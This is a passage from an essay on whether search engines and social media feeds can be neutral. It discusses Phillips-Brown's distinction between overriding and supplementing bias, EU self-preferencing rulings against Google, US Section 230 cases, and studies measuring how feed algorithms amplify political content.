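Predictability is a weaker reason to favor neutrality, because an engine's estimate of relevance is itself hard to predict. Goldman quotes Grimmelmann's remark that a search engine "will disagree with itself over time". A shop owner might like to know that only relevance will affect her ranking, but she could plan more easily around a published rule that demotes pages that take more than three seconds to load. Such a rule may well bring in an external value, though.

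A promise of neutrality can earn trust only while people believe it. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* suggests that insisting science is value-free, when it plainly isn't, may undermine public trust, and that scientists would do better to be open about how values influence their judgement. The paper is about science and doesn't measure trust in search engines. Still, if a company says objectivity forbids it to change a result and later changes similar results, people have less reason to believe its next appeal to objectivity.

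Auditing a system for the absence of values may be no easier than arguing about which values it ought to have. *Objectivity for the research worker* points out that nobody has access to scientists' intentions, so nobody can judge whether values influenced their decisions. Phillips-Brown's condition has the same drawback, since the two engines with identical results differ only in why an engineer set a number. An auditor can more easily look for clear cases of overriding, in which a page that is worse in every respect ranks first.

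### A rule for people who can't be trusted

The best defence of neutrality is that a flat rule against external values may work better than judging each value on its merits, if the judges have bad incentives. Google's founders gave an early reason to worry about such incentives in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page 1998), where they wrote that they expected engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers. Among their own prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which an engine that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query.

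Brin and Page worried less about open corruption than about small adjustments. An engine called OpenText reportedly sold top positions, and the uproar helped put it out of business. But if an engine slightly raised the scores of friendly companies and lowered those of competitors, even experts would struggle to notice. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic.

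A flat ban on overriding relevance can do better than judging each case, as an invented example shows. Suppose people propose 100 reasons to override relevance, of which twenty would each do 10 units of good and eighty would each do 5 units of harm. A flat ban prevents both the good and the harm, so its total is zero. A careful committee that approves 90 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones does 180 units of good and 40 of harm, a net gain of 140. If its members profit from advertising and approve 60 per cent of the bad proposals, the harm rises to 240 units and the result is a net loss of 60. With these numbers, the ban is better whenever the committee approves bad proposals at more than half the rate at which it approves good ones.

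The philosophers Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga defend a rule of this kind for science in *Sisyphean Science* (2023). They grant, for the sake of argument, that value-free science is both unattainable and undesirable. But they hold that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, because pursuing a goal can be worthwhile even if reaching it would not be. They compare this to detachment from desire, where trying to want less could do a person good even though complete detachment might not. If they are right, Phillips-Brown's arguments against neutrality as an end would not rule it out as a working rule for engineers.

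*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) similarly argues that political neutrality is in many ways desirable and that developers can approximate it, though often with trade-offs.

However, getting closer to an impossible goal isn't always an improvement. Suppose a search engine favours its owner's shops and also blocks child abuse material. If it stopped blocking the material, it would have one fewer external value but be much worse. A sensible rule therefore needs exceptions, and somebody has to choose them. This still involves much less discretion than having a committee consider every proposal afresh.

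The rule also gives little guidance where relevance doesn't settle the order. An engineer who acts as if only relevance mattered still has to set the weights, and she may not think to ask who loses from her choices. Phillips-Brown has this danger in mind when he says that people who aspire to neutrality blind themselves to the real questions. So the argument from bad incentives is a good argument for a ban on overriding relevance, with a few published exceptions, but it doesn't support a ban on every external value. A self-interested company can formally comply with that broader ban and still decide close calls in its own favor.

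### Judging a value in its role

A defender of neutrality might say she only ever meant that, if relevance is worth having, there is a presumption against overriding it. Phillips-Brown need not disagree, since he says the question of whether to override relevance can also be put as the question of how far it is worth pursuing. But the strength of the presumption then depends on how good the aim is. Suppose a program finds former smokers who are likely to relapse and shows them cigarette advertisements. An engineer who secretly made it show them advice on staying off cigarettes would be overriding its aim. She might owe her employer an explanation, but the former smokers would lose nothing by missing the advertisements. Douglas describes a related argument by Daniel Hicks, who holds that the drug industry's ultimate aim is health, so a company that distorts research for profit defeats the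 purpose of its own industry.

How much a value harms users depends on how far it changes the results. Putting a slightly less relevant page first delays a searcher by a few seconds, while removing the only page that answers her question may leave her without an answer. A value that only supplements relevance doesn't make her results less relevant, but it can still do great harm to other people. Suppose a dominant engine and a rival shop have pages that are incomparable in relevance for 1,000 different queries. A fair draw would give each of them about 500 first places. If the engine lets profit decide, it takes all 1,000 without once ranking a less relevant page above a more relevant one. If there were forty small engines, the shop could still do well on the others, but it can't if it depends on this one.

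It also matters who decides when a value should override relevance. Grimmelmann's *The Google Dilemma* uses the query "tiananmen" to show how political a search can be. A government that removes pages about the massacre overrides relevance, just as a filter for child abuse does. The values are very different, and so is the danger, because the government benefits from the block it imposes. Regulators bring risks too. Grimmelmann predicted that search neutrality would fall to regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator.

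Searchers could make more of these choices themselves. One proposal that Grimmelmann discussed on Laboratorium would have let users choose whose maps or news appeared among their results. He found it elegant but doubted that it would work, because a search engine must also decide when to show a map at all, and it can't easily compare an outsider's map with its other results. A more basic problem is that a searcher's choices can harm other people. Someone who asks for slower but more thorough results gives up his own time, but giving someone the images of child abuse he asks for harms the children in them, who have no say in the choice.

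## Keeping one kind of value out of a ranking

A company accused of tilting its results usually has to show only that a particular kind of value didn't affect them. Lamar Smith wanted to know about Google's politics, and the Raffs wanted to know whether Google's interest in shopping had lowered Foundem's ranking. Phillips-Brown calls this narrower condition *local neutrality*. A search engine is locally neutral with respect to political values only if no political value plays any role in how it ranks pages, even if other values do. *Global* neutrality, which he thinks is impossible, rules out external values of every kind.

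His argument against global neutrality doesn't rule out local neutrality, because an engine can use a nonpolitical value to decide between pages that it can't rank by relevance. An engine that always put the faster-loading page first in such cases would be locally neutral about politics, though not globally neutral. A hiring program could likewise ignore race and use the order of application to rank applicants whose merits can't be compared.

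Both sides of the search dispute could therefore narrow their claims to one kind of value. Google could avow only political neutrality when someone accuses it of favouring a party, and the Raffs' movement could demand only that an operator's financial interests stay out of the ranking. Pichai had already narrowed his claim in his written statement to Congress, where he promised only to run the company without political bias. But Phillips-Brown thinks people can still have a legitimate complaint against a company that keeps such a promise.

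### Two parties with low rankings

He imagines an engine whose operators favour no party but heavily weight salience, the dimension of relevance that favours whatever is already prominent. Pages about the P Party, which is small and struggles to get noticed, rank low because they aren't salient, and this makes the party even harder to notice. Pages about the Q Party also rank low, but they are less relevant than pages about its rivals however the operators weight the dimensions. The table uses invented scores and reduces relevance to two dimensions.

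| | Salience | Informativeness | Score with weights 0.6, 0.4 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established party | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| P Party | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Q Party | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The established party ranks above the P Party when salience has more than a third of the weight, and below it when salience has less. If any weight for salience from 0.2 to 0.7 is compatible with relevance, then relevance does not determine which of these two pages ranks higher. The Q Party scores lower than both rivals on both dimensions, so it comes last at every weight.

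Phillips-Brown concludes that the P Party has standing to complain, because the operators could just as well have given salience less weight. The Q Party does not, because its low position is "deserved" insofar as the engine aims at relevance, and no change of weights would raise it.

The P Party's complaint is weaker than it first appears. If the operators lower the weight on salience to 0.3, the established party drops to second place and can complain just as truthfully that they could have weighted salience more. Anyone who loses out when an open question is decided can make this complaint, so it can't establish a right to the higher position. At most it establishes a right to be told why the operators chose these weights. The P Party has a better argument, which is that its obscurity lowers its ranking and its low ranking keeps it obscure, while an established party that slips to second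 place remains well known. That argument is about the consequences of the weights, so it would be just as good if the operators had political motives for choosing them.

Phillips-Brown extends the example to small businesses, which are often less salient than big ones. (He writes that the less salience counts, the lower they rank, but his argument works only if the reverse is true.) An engine that weights salience heavily can hurt them even if its owner's profits had no influence on the weights. He suggests that the search neutrality movement might therefore demand more than local neutrality, by asking operators not to use weights that benefit their own businesses, even unintentionally.

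### Intention, effect and treatment

On a related issue, Phillips-Brown cites the political philosopher Alan Patten, who distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effects in a 2011 paper about the state. "Aim" here means what a government is trying to do, so "intention" is a clearer word. A town that bans loudspeakers after ten at night so that people can sleep doesn't intend to burden any religion, but the ban burdens one that broadcasts a late call to prayer. Google's claim to be politically neutral, if true, is about its intention, while the P Party is complaining about an effect.

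Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve, and an operator may have to give up neutral intentions to get it. Phillips-Brown suspects that every weighting gives some political advantage to somebody, though he leaves others to substantiate this. The invented scores suggest he may be right. A salience weight of exactly one third would tie the established party with the P Party, at about 6.3 each, but would put one of them ahead on the next query, where the pages have different scores. The operators could even out the results only by checking how each party was doing and adjusting the ranking to suit. Political considerations would then affect the ranking, so the engine would no longer be locally neutral about politics.

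Patten defended a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life even if some flourish more than others. A town that lends its hall to every religious group on the same terms meets this standard, even if only one group fills it. Anyone can check this without knowing the councillors' intentions or how many worshippers attend. European law on search engines has moved towards a similar standard.

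### The Google Shopping case

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for self-preferencing, in a case that began with the Raffs' complaint. The Commission relied on Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. According to a submission by the Knight Georgetown Institute to the British competition authority, the Commission required Google not to discriminate on its results page. In such cases the Commission generally sets high-level principles and lets the company decide how to comply.

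Google lost its appeal to the EU's General Court in 2021. The Court of Justice dismissed its final appeal on 10 September 2024, as The New Daily's *Google loses EU antitrust shopping case* (2024) reported. Self-preferencing does not in itself breach Article 102. According to The Verge Today's *Google EU antitrust shopping comparison loses appeal* (2021), the breach lies in its potential harmful effects, such as stifling better products from rivals, and the General Court said it had seen enough evidence of harm. The law in this case therefore depended on effects on competition, which a small engine that favoured its own shops might never have.

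Phillips-Brown says that the EU fined Google for ranking its own pages above more relevant ones, but this simplifies the case. The General Court objected that results from rival comparison services could never get the same treatment as Google's, even when they were more relevant, because certain algorithms tended to demote rivals and Google reserved its most prominent boxes for itself. The court could object to this unequal treatment without deciding which service was more relevant to any particular query.

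### A ban on self-preferencing

Seven years passed between the fine and the final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, instead sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission designates. Article 6(5) prohibits gatekeepers from treating their own services more favourably in ranking than similar third-party services, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. Google has had to comply with these rules for Google Search since 7 March 2024.

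On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was in breach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) names Alphabet's services for comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the three conditions that the Commission applied:

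1. Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from or additional to Google Search, and that appears among or beside the search results.
2. Third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks there.
3. Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

Google's main defence concerned the first condition. The Commission counts a box on the results page as a separate service if people can use it for something beyond searching, such as comparing hotel offers before booking, translating a phrase or playing a game. A box is also separate if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources rather than by searching the whole web. The sports pane counts because Google fills it mostly with licensed data, while sports sites such as Kicker.de appear as ordinary results. The solitaire game that Google programmed itself and shows for the query "play solitaire" also counts.

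Alphabet replied that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that the Commission needed evidence of what users expect before it could say that a box had a different purpose. The Commission accepted that results can take any form, but it judged the purpose of each box by its functions, without surveys. The two sides disagreed about what a search engine is for, and they argued over the statutory definition, which describes a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Alphabet read this as the minimum that a search engine must do, while the Commission used it as a limit on what counts as search.

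The evidence for the third condition came largely from the layout of the page. Google offered rival comparison sites an enhanced box, while its own products unit had a dedicated tab at the top of the results and a preview page with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies. Panels about restaurants had buttons for directions and sometimes for reserving a table, which opened Google Maps. Rival services had no comparable link to their own maps.

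The Commission fined Google €460 million, about 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's 2025 turnover. The legal maximum was 10 per cent, or roughly €35.6 billion. The Commission treated it as a mitigating circumstance that the decision was among the first under the Act. It gave Google 60 days to end the breach, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the prominence of its own.

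Google objected to the finding and the remedy. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker wrote for the company that it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. The objection has some force, because a company can treat everyone equally by making its results worse for everyone. But the order lets Google keep these features if it gives similar services the same prominence, so removing them is partly Google's choice.

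Equal treatment also has to be between particular groups, and the choice of groups matters. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which the European railway association published on the day of the decision, called the decision an important milestone but said it remained unresolved how compliance would work in practice. A remedy that satisfied ticket-comparison sites might hurt a railway that sells its own tickets. If Google gave those sites a box as large as its own, it would be treating them and itself equally, but the railway's page would move further down. The newspaper that drew lots for its interview had the same problem with candidates and parties.

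The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with its results, or AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to both, and leaves them to further dialogue. The three conditions don't settle the matter by themselves, because a written summary could be seen as a way of presenting search results or as a separate service that competes with other chatbots. Rijo cites a Frankfurt ruling on AI Overviews in which the court interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly, but acknowledges that it is unresolved whether the summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

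Google said on the day of the decision that it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). An appeal would not suspend its duty to comply. The appeal Google announced on 29 September concerned another order from the same month, which requires it to share data with other search engines and open Android to rival AI services, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reported.

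### Whether the ban needs a correct ranking

Article 6(5) requires equal treatment, which the Commission measures by the relative prominence of the services on the page. Rijo reports that the Commission saw no need to analyse harm, so the test does not depend on effects. It does not depend on intention either, although Google's state of mind mattered for the fine. The Commission found that the company had been at least negligent and "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rule.

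The ban therefore differs from local neutrality about an operator's finances, and a search engine can violate either without violating the other. If engineers had built Google's hotel map only because travellers found it quicker, without considering revenue, no financial value would have played a role. The map could still break the ban if Google denied similar services the same prominence. An engine that raises the pages of shops that buy advertisements from it lets money affect the ranking, but this is not self-preferencing because the engine isn't favouring a service of its own.

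What the law gains by this is a test that regulators can apply. Grimmelmann had objected that they could not enforce relevance as a standard, but to find unequal treatment they only have to compare how an engine handles two similar services with different owners. One can write the idea as an equation. Let S(x, o) be the score of a service with features x and owner o. Equal treatment requires that

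S(x, Google) = S(x, rival)

for every set of features x. The engine that adds 0.1 to the score of its owner's pages fails this test, since two equally good maps get different scores, and a regulator can object without having any view about how to measure the relevance of maps.

A company can favour itself and still satisfy the equation. Google could apply one rule to all maps but give a great deal of weight to a feature that only its own map has, such as a link to the user's Google account. The equation would hold because the feature is part of x. A regulator who objects must argue that the feature should count for less, which is the P Party's complaint, and for that she does need some idea of what searchers want. She also needs one to decide which services are similar. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said when the fine was announced that the best products should succeed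 "because they're better". Article 6(5) removes one reason why worse products might win, though it provides no way to judge which products are better.

### Pilaf and propaganda

In American courts, equal treatment has served mostly as a defence. Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, her family sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether it also covers recommendations.

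At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Thomas used pilaf videos as a comparison when discussing an algorithm that works "generically", whatever the subject. This is a local neutrality about the content of videos, and it concerns how the algorithm treats them. Justice Sotomayor's example of collusion with the Islamic State depends on intention. The family's complaint was closer to one about effects.

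Thomas's comparison is good evidence that YouTube had not taken the Islamic State's side. But whether YouTube's algorithm was neutral about terrorist videos is a separate question from whether the company took enough care over them. A company can be at fault for treating two things alike when one of them is dangerous, as a chemist's shop would be if it sold poison on the same terms as soap.

In May 2023 the Court sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without ruling on Section 230. It did so because of its decision that day in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which also concerned the Islamic State's use of social media. Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that the platforms' algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". Matching some of the group's posts with some users therefore did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack.

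After *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), neutrality may be a legal disadvantage for platforms. The case concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards about content, and that the First Amendment protects this. The Court expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A company therefore has a reason to call its algorithm neutral when someone sues it over a recommendation, but an editor when a state tries to regulate it.

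TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died attempting it. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, relying on *Moody*, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect it. The platforms had not wanted *Moody* to be read this way. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if she had found the video through TikTok's search function. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit took a different view in a case about Facebook and the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that Section 230 covers the ranking of users' posts because arranging material is part of what a publisher does. On that reasoning, a company doesn't have to show that its algorithm is neutral.

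## Bias when there is no neutral baseline

If no search engine or feed is neutral, they all seem biased, and it is hard to see how anyone can object to one in particular. The philosopher Louise Antony raised this problem in a 1993 paper on feminist theories of knowledge. If bias is "ubiquitous and ineliminable", she asked, "what are we complaining about?" She was thinking of philosophers who accused science of a male bias but also denied that anyone could inquire without bias. She answered that some biases are good. Children, for example, could not learn a language from the speech they hear without a strong tendency to guess some grammars rather than others. Antony therefore proposed judging a bias by whether it leads people towards the truth or away from it.

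In 2014 the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that calling a search algorithm biased implies that there is an unbiased judgement of relevance, which the algorithm fails to match. He thought no such judgement was available, so disputes about bias have "no solid ground to fall back on".

Phillips-Brown replies that a neutral baseline is often available, since some pages are plainly more relevant to a query than others. He calls an engine *overriding biased* if an external value overrides relevance, and *supplementing biased* if one supplements it. He thinks operators can avoid overriding bias but not supplementing bias. He therefore sees no reason to be sceptical about complaints of overriding bias, but he would dismiss a complaint that says only that an engine is supplementing biased. A critic can still object to the particular value that supplements relevance.

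Gillespie could answer that a few clear cases don't amount to a measure of relevance, and that real disputes, like the one over Foundem, are about close cases. Under Phillips-Brown's distinction, the Raffs could still have a complaint about Google's reasons. They would have to show that Google decided a close case based on its own profit, which even a perfect measure of relevance wouldn't show.

His definitions also make "biased" a weaker criticism than it sounds, since they apply the word to an engine that removes child abuse material.

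### Large sites and "Black girls"

Phillips-Brown mentions two well-known findings about search as examples of bias that operators could have avoided. He doesn't say whether either bias was overriding or supplementing, and deciding is harder than it seems.

The older finding concerns large websites. In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically excluded some types of site in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. In a companion article, *Defining the Web* (2000), they cited an estimate that no engine covered more than 16 per cent of the web, then about 800 million pages. A page that isn't in the index can't appear in the results, however relevant it is. If an operator left pages out to save money, it put cost ahead of relevance whenever a missing page was better than the ones returned.

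Indexed pages ranked high if many other sites linked to them, especially sites that had many links themselves. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, Introna and Nissenbaum feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the rest. But engineers may have counted links only because they thought links were the best available evidence of relevance. In that case no external value influenced the ranking, and the engine was biased in neither of Phillips-Brown's senses, even if it consistently underrated small sites.

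An engine that ranks pages by counting links can also create the evidence that seems to justify its rankings. Suppose two pages are equally good, but one has eleven links and the other has ten. The engine puts the first on top, so more people find it. Each month, the first page gains seven new links and the second gains three. After a year, the first has 95 links and the second has 46. An auditor who used links as the standard would conclude that the engine had ranked the pages correctly.

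Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would correct such biases, and they wanted engines to disclose their rules and treat sites more equally. Ten years later, Granka (2010) reviewed which of the early worries about search engines still applied, and argued that technical changes required new ways of measuring diversity online. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) argues that ranking by links has changed the structure of the web over the long term in ways that favour capital.

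The second finding comes from Safiya Noble, who was looking online for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces when she found that the query "black girls" returned pornography. Gillespie's scepticism is not very convincing here, because a page about girls' hobbies is more relevant to Noble's purpose than a pornographic one under any sensible weighting.

But the ranking showed an overriding bias only if an external value caused it. Noble blamed commercial interests as well as racism. If Google ranked the pornography highly because it was profitable, profit overrode relevance. But if the software had learned from what most people clicked on after typing those words, and nobody had checked the results, the ranking may have been a careless mistake with no external value behind it. The girls would be no better off, and most people would still call the results biased.

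### A departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) offers an account that covers such mistakes. Roughly, Kelly holds that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that reads too high as often as too low is only unreliable. The scale's bias needn't result from anyone's values.

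By Kelly's account, the results for "black girls" were biased whatever caused them, because they consistently departed from relevance in one direction. This account also suggests an answer to Gillespie. You can discover that a scale is biased by putting a known weight on it, even if you have no perfect scale to compare it with. Similarly, you can test a search engine for bias using cases where it is clear what is relevant.

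| Case | Phillips-Brown's definitions | Kelly's account |
|---|---|---|
| An engine ranks its owner's shops above better ones | Overriding bias | Bias, with relevance as the norm |
| An engine decides every close call in its owner's favour | Supplementing bias | Bias only if there is a further norm, such as even-handedness between competitors |
| Careless use of click data fills the results for "black girls" with pornography | Neither kind of bias | Bias, with relevance as the norm |
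| An engine removes child abuse material | Overriding bias | Bias only if relevance is the right norm for such material |
| An engine makes mistakes that favour nobody in particular | Neither kind of bias | Inaccuracy without bias |

The account's drawback is that a critic has to defend the norm. When two results are about equally relevant, ranking either one first doesn't depart from relevance, so a rival shop that loses every such close call must argue that a search engine owes its competitors even-handed treatment. Still, this account seems to be the best answer to Antony's question. People can complain about departures from norms they are prepared to defend, even if no system is free of every bias.

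Relevance is a fairly well-accepted norm for search engines. There is no similar agreement about what a social media feed is for, so critics usually judge a feed by comparing it with another feed.

### Amplified compared with what

People who say that an algorithm "amplifies" something usually have a ratio like this in mind:

amplification = views under the algorithm / views under the baseline

An algorithm amplifies posts if they get more views than they would under a chosen baseline, and demotes them if they get fewer. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) list three possible baselines: a chronological feed, a random feed and an earlier version of the same algorithm. They say that no baseline is universally correct or neutral. Suppose a party's posts get 120 views in the current feed. The algorithm raises their views by 20 per cent compared with a chronological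 feed that would give them 100, triples them compared with a random feed that would give them 40, and cuts them by a fifth compared with last year's version, which would give them 150.

The usual choice of baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An American bill from 2021 would have made companies liable if their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to violence offline, but it exempted feeds in chronological order. But sorting by date rewards accounts for posting often. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once. A chronological feed also depends on whom people follow, which the platform has already influenced through its search function, account suggestions and ranking of posts.

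Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated this problem in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their imaginary platform has 100 accounts with the same range of interests. At each step, every account posts a random number representing its current interests, and the software shows each user the posts closest to her own. It favours some accounts by subtracting a bonus from their posts' distance before ranking them. Each user has a 5 per cent chance of following any account she is shown. After 50 steps, Lum and Lazovich measured amplification by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of the accounts that users now followed.

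When the bonus had been the same all along, the comparison detected no amplification, however large the bonus was. Users already followed so many of the favoured accounts that those accounts were just as prominent in the chronological feed. If the first 50 steps had been free of bias, a large bonus would have shown up as about four times as many views. When a large bonus later shrank, the favoured accounts appeared to be demoted, although the software still favoured them. The simulation is crude, since real people don't follow accounts at random, but the problem can arise wherever people follow accounts because an algorithm showed them those accounts.

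A random feed avoids this dependence only if it draws from the whole platform, and then much of it would be in languages the reader doesn't know. The platform would also have to decide whether to draw from posts or accounts. If one account posts nine times a day and another posts once, drawing from posts gives the first account 90 per cent of the places, while drawing from accounts gives it half.

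An earlier version of the algorithm is a good baseline for measuring the effect of an update, but it has whatever biases that version had. If each of twenty updates raises a party's audience by 5 per cent, each comparison with the previous version will show only a small change, but together the updates will multiply the audience by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.

Even when everyone agrees on a baseline, comparing results with it can mislead. Stray and colleagues point out that a party's posts may get many views because the algorithm favours them or because people engage with them more. Users and publishers also change their behaviour in response to the algorithm. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt. When Facebook reduced the reach of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime.

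Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a neutral baseline. A platform could count how many people see overtly harmful posts. In disputes about favouritism, it could measure how unequally the algorithm distributes views between groups and how satisfied readers are with what they see. These measures also depend on norms, namely that nobody should see certain posts or that a very unequal distribution needs a justification. But people can argue about those norms openly, which is harder when a norm is hidden in the choice of a baseline.

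### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from their ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. If chronological order is neutral, then Meta's algorithms were biased against untrustworthy sources, but that is hardly a reason to criticise them.

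That experiment tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the switch in both directions. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

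Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with somewhat more conservative views.

| Outcome for people who started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
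| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

To find out what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6 per cent of the chronological ones. The share of liberal posts hardly differed, at 33.0 and 32.0 per cent. Posts from news organisations fell most, from 26.7 per cent of the chronological feeds to 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic ones.

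Compared with a chronological feed, X's algorithm favoured conservatives. But users in the experiment saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in both feeds, so someone who thinks the two sides should get equal space would say the algorithm favoured liberals. The experiment can't show which baseline is right. It can show how the algorithm affects people who start using it, which doesn't require assuming that the chronological feed is neutral.

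The experiment also found the effect that Lum and Lazovich had simulated, this time among real users. People who switched to the algorithm started following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning an algorithm off does so little, since people keep following the accounts they found through it.

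That explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the experiment. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The effects on opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

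### Which accounts gained

An algorithm can favour conservative posts even if nobody programmed it to. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in data from Twitter (now X). Other researchers had recorded the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American users at the same moments in February 2023. About three quarters of the users leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar users who leaned left.

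Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the algorithmic feeds, even among Democrats. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, gained the most. His account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched users and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec also gained, while the Associated Press and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost the most.

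The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to see which characteristics were associated with a gain. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account, whether and how it was verified, and how it posted, including how often it stirred up conflict. Attention from Musk had the largest effect. They concluded that right-leaning accounts probably gained because they posted more provocatively and got more attention from Musk, not because of their politics as such.

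This conclusion may be too generous to the platform. Musk interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts and 28 of the left-leaning ones, compared with the roughly 48 and 55 expected if his politics had made no difference. If he chose these accounts partly for their politics, controlling for his attention removes some of the political favouritism that the regression was meant to detect. Even after all the controls, left-leaning accounts lost ground compared with politically neutral ones. The study is observational, as its authors stress, so it can't establish causation.

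But if provocation explains most of the gain, and the engineers wanted only to hold people's attention, the algorithm might be locally neutral about politics while still helping whichever side was angrier. Whether it has an overriding bias depends on the aim of the feed. The researchers who first collected these feeds found that the algorithmic ones contained more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, though users didn't necessarily say they preferred them. If the feed is meant to show people what they want, and they don't want these posts, a critic can complain of overriding bias without comparing the feed to a baseline.

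### Letting users choose the values

Some researchers have tried to avoid both arguments by asking users which values to rank their feeds by. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension that lets people reorder their X feeds with a library of 78 values. They collected 145 candidates from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped those that nobody could detect in a single post, such as diversity of content, or that depended too much on personal taste. This left 111 values, and they merged those that tended to occur in the same posts.

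A language model grades each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has selected, and the user gives each value a positive or negative weight. The extension then ranks the posts by their weighted totals. Ten of the twelve people interviewed preferred the full library of values to a shorter list from a single source. In a test with 257 people, those who had the full library used about half of its values on average. They often promoted wisdom and usefulness and demoted spam.

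The larger test also showed that the list of values affects the results. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who could choose only from a shorter list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise values to use instead, such as tolerance or compassion. If they are right, the weight a person gives to equality depends on which other values are on the list, and someone has to choose those values. For instance, when Kolluri and colleagues merged two overlapping values, their program kept whichever came first.

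*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses a more systematic list, the nineteen basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz arranged these in a circle, with values that tend to conflict, such as achievement and caring, on opposite sides. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and users set a slider from −1 to 1 for each value.

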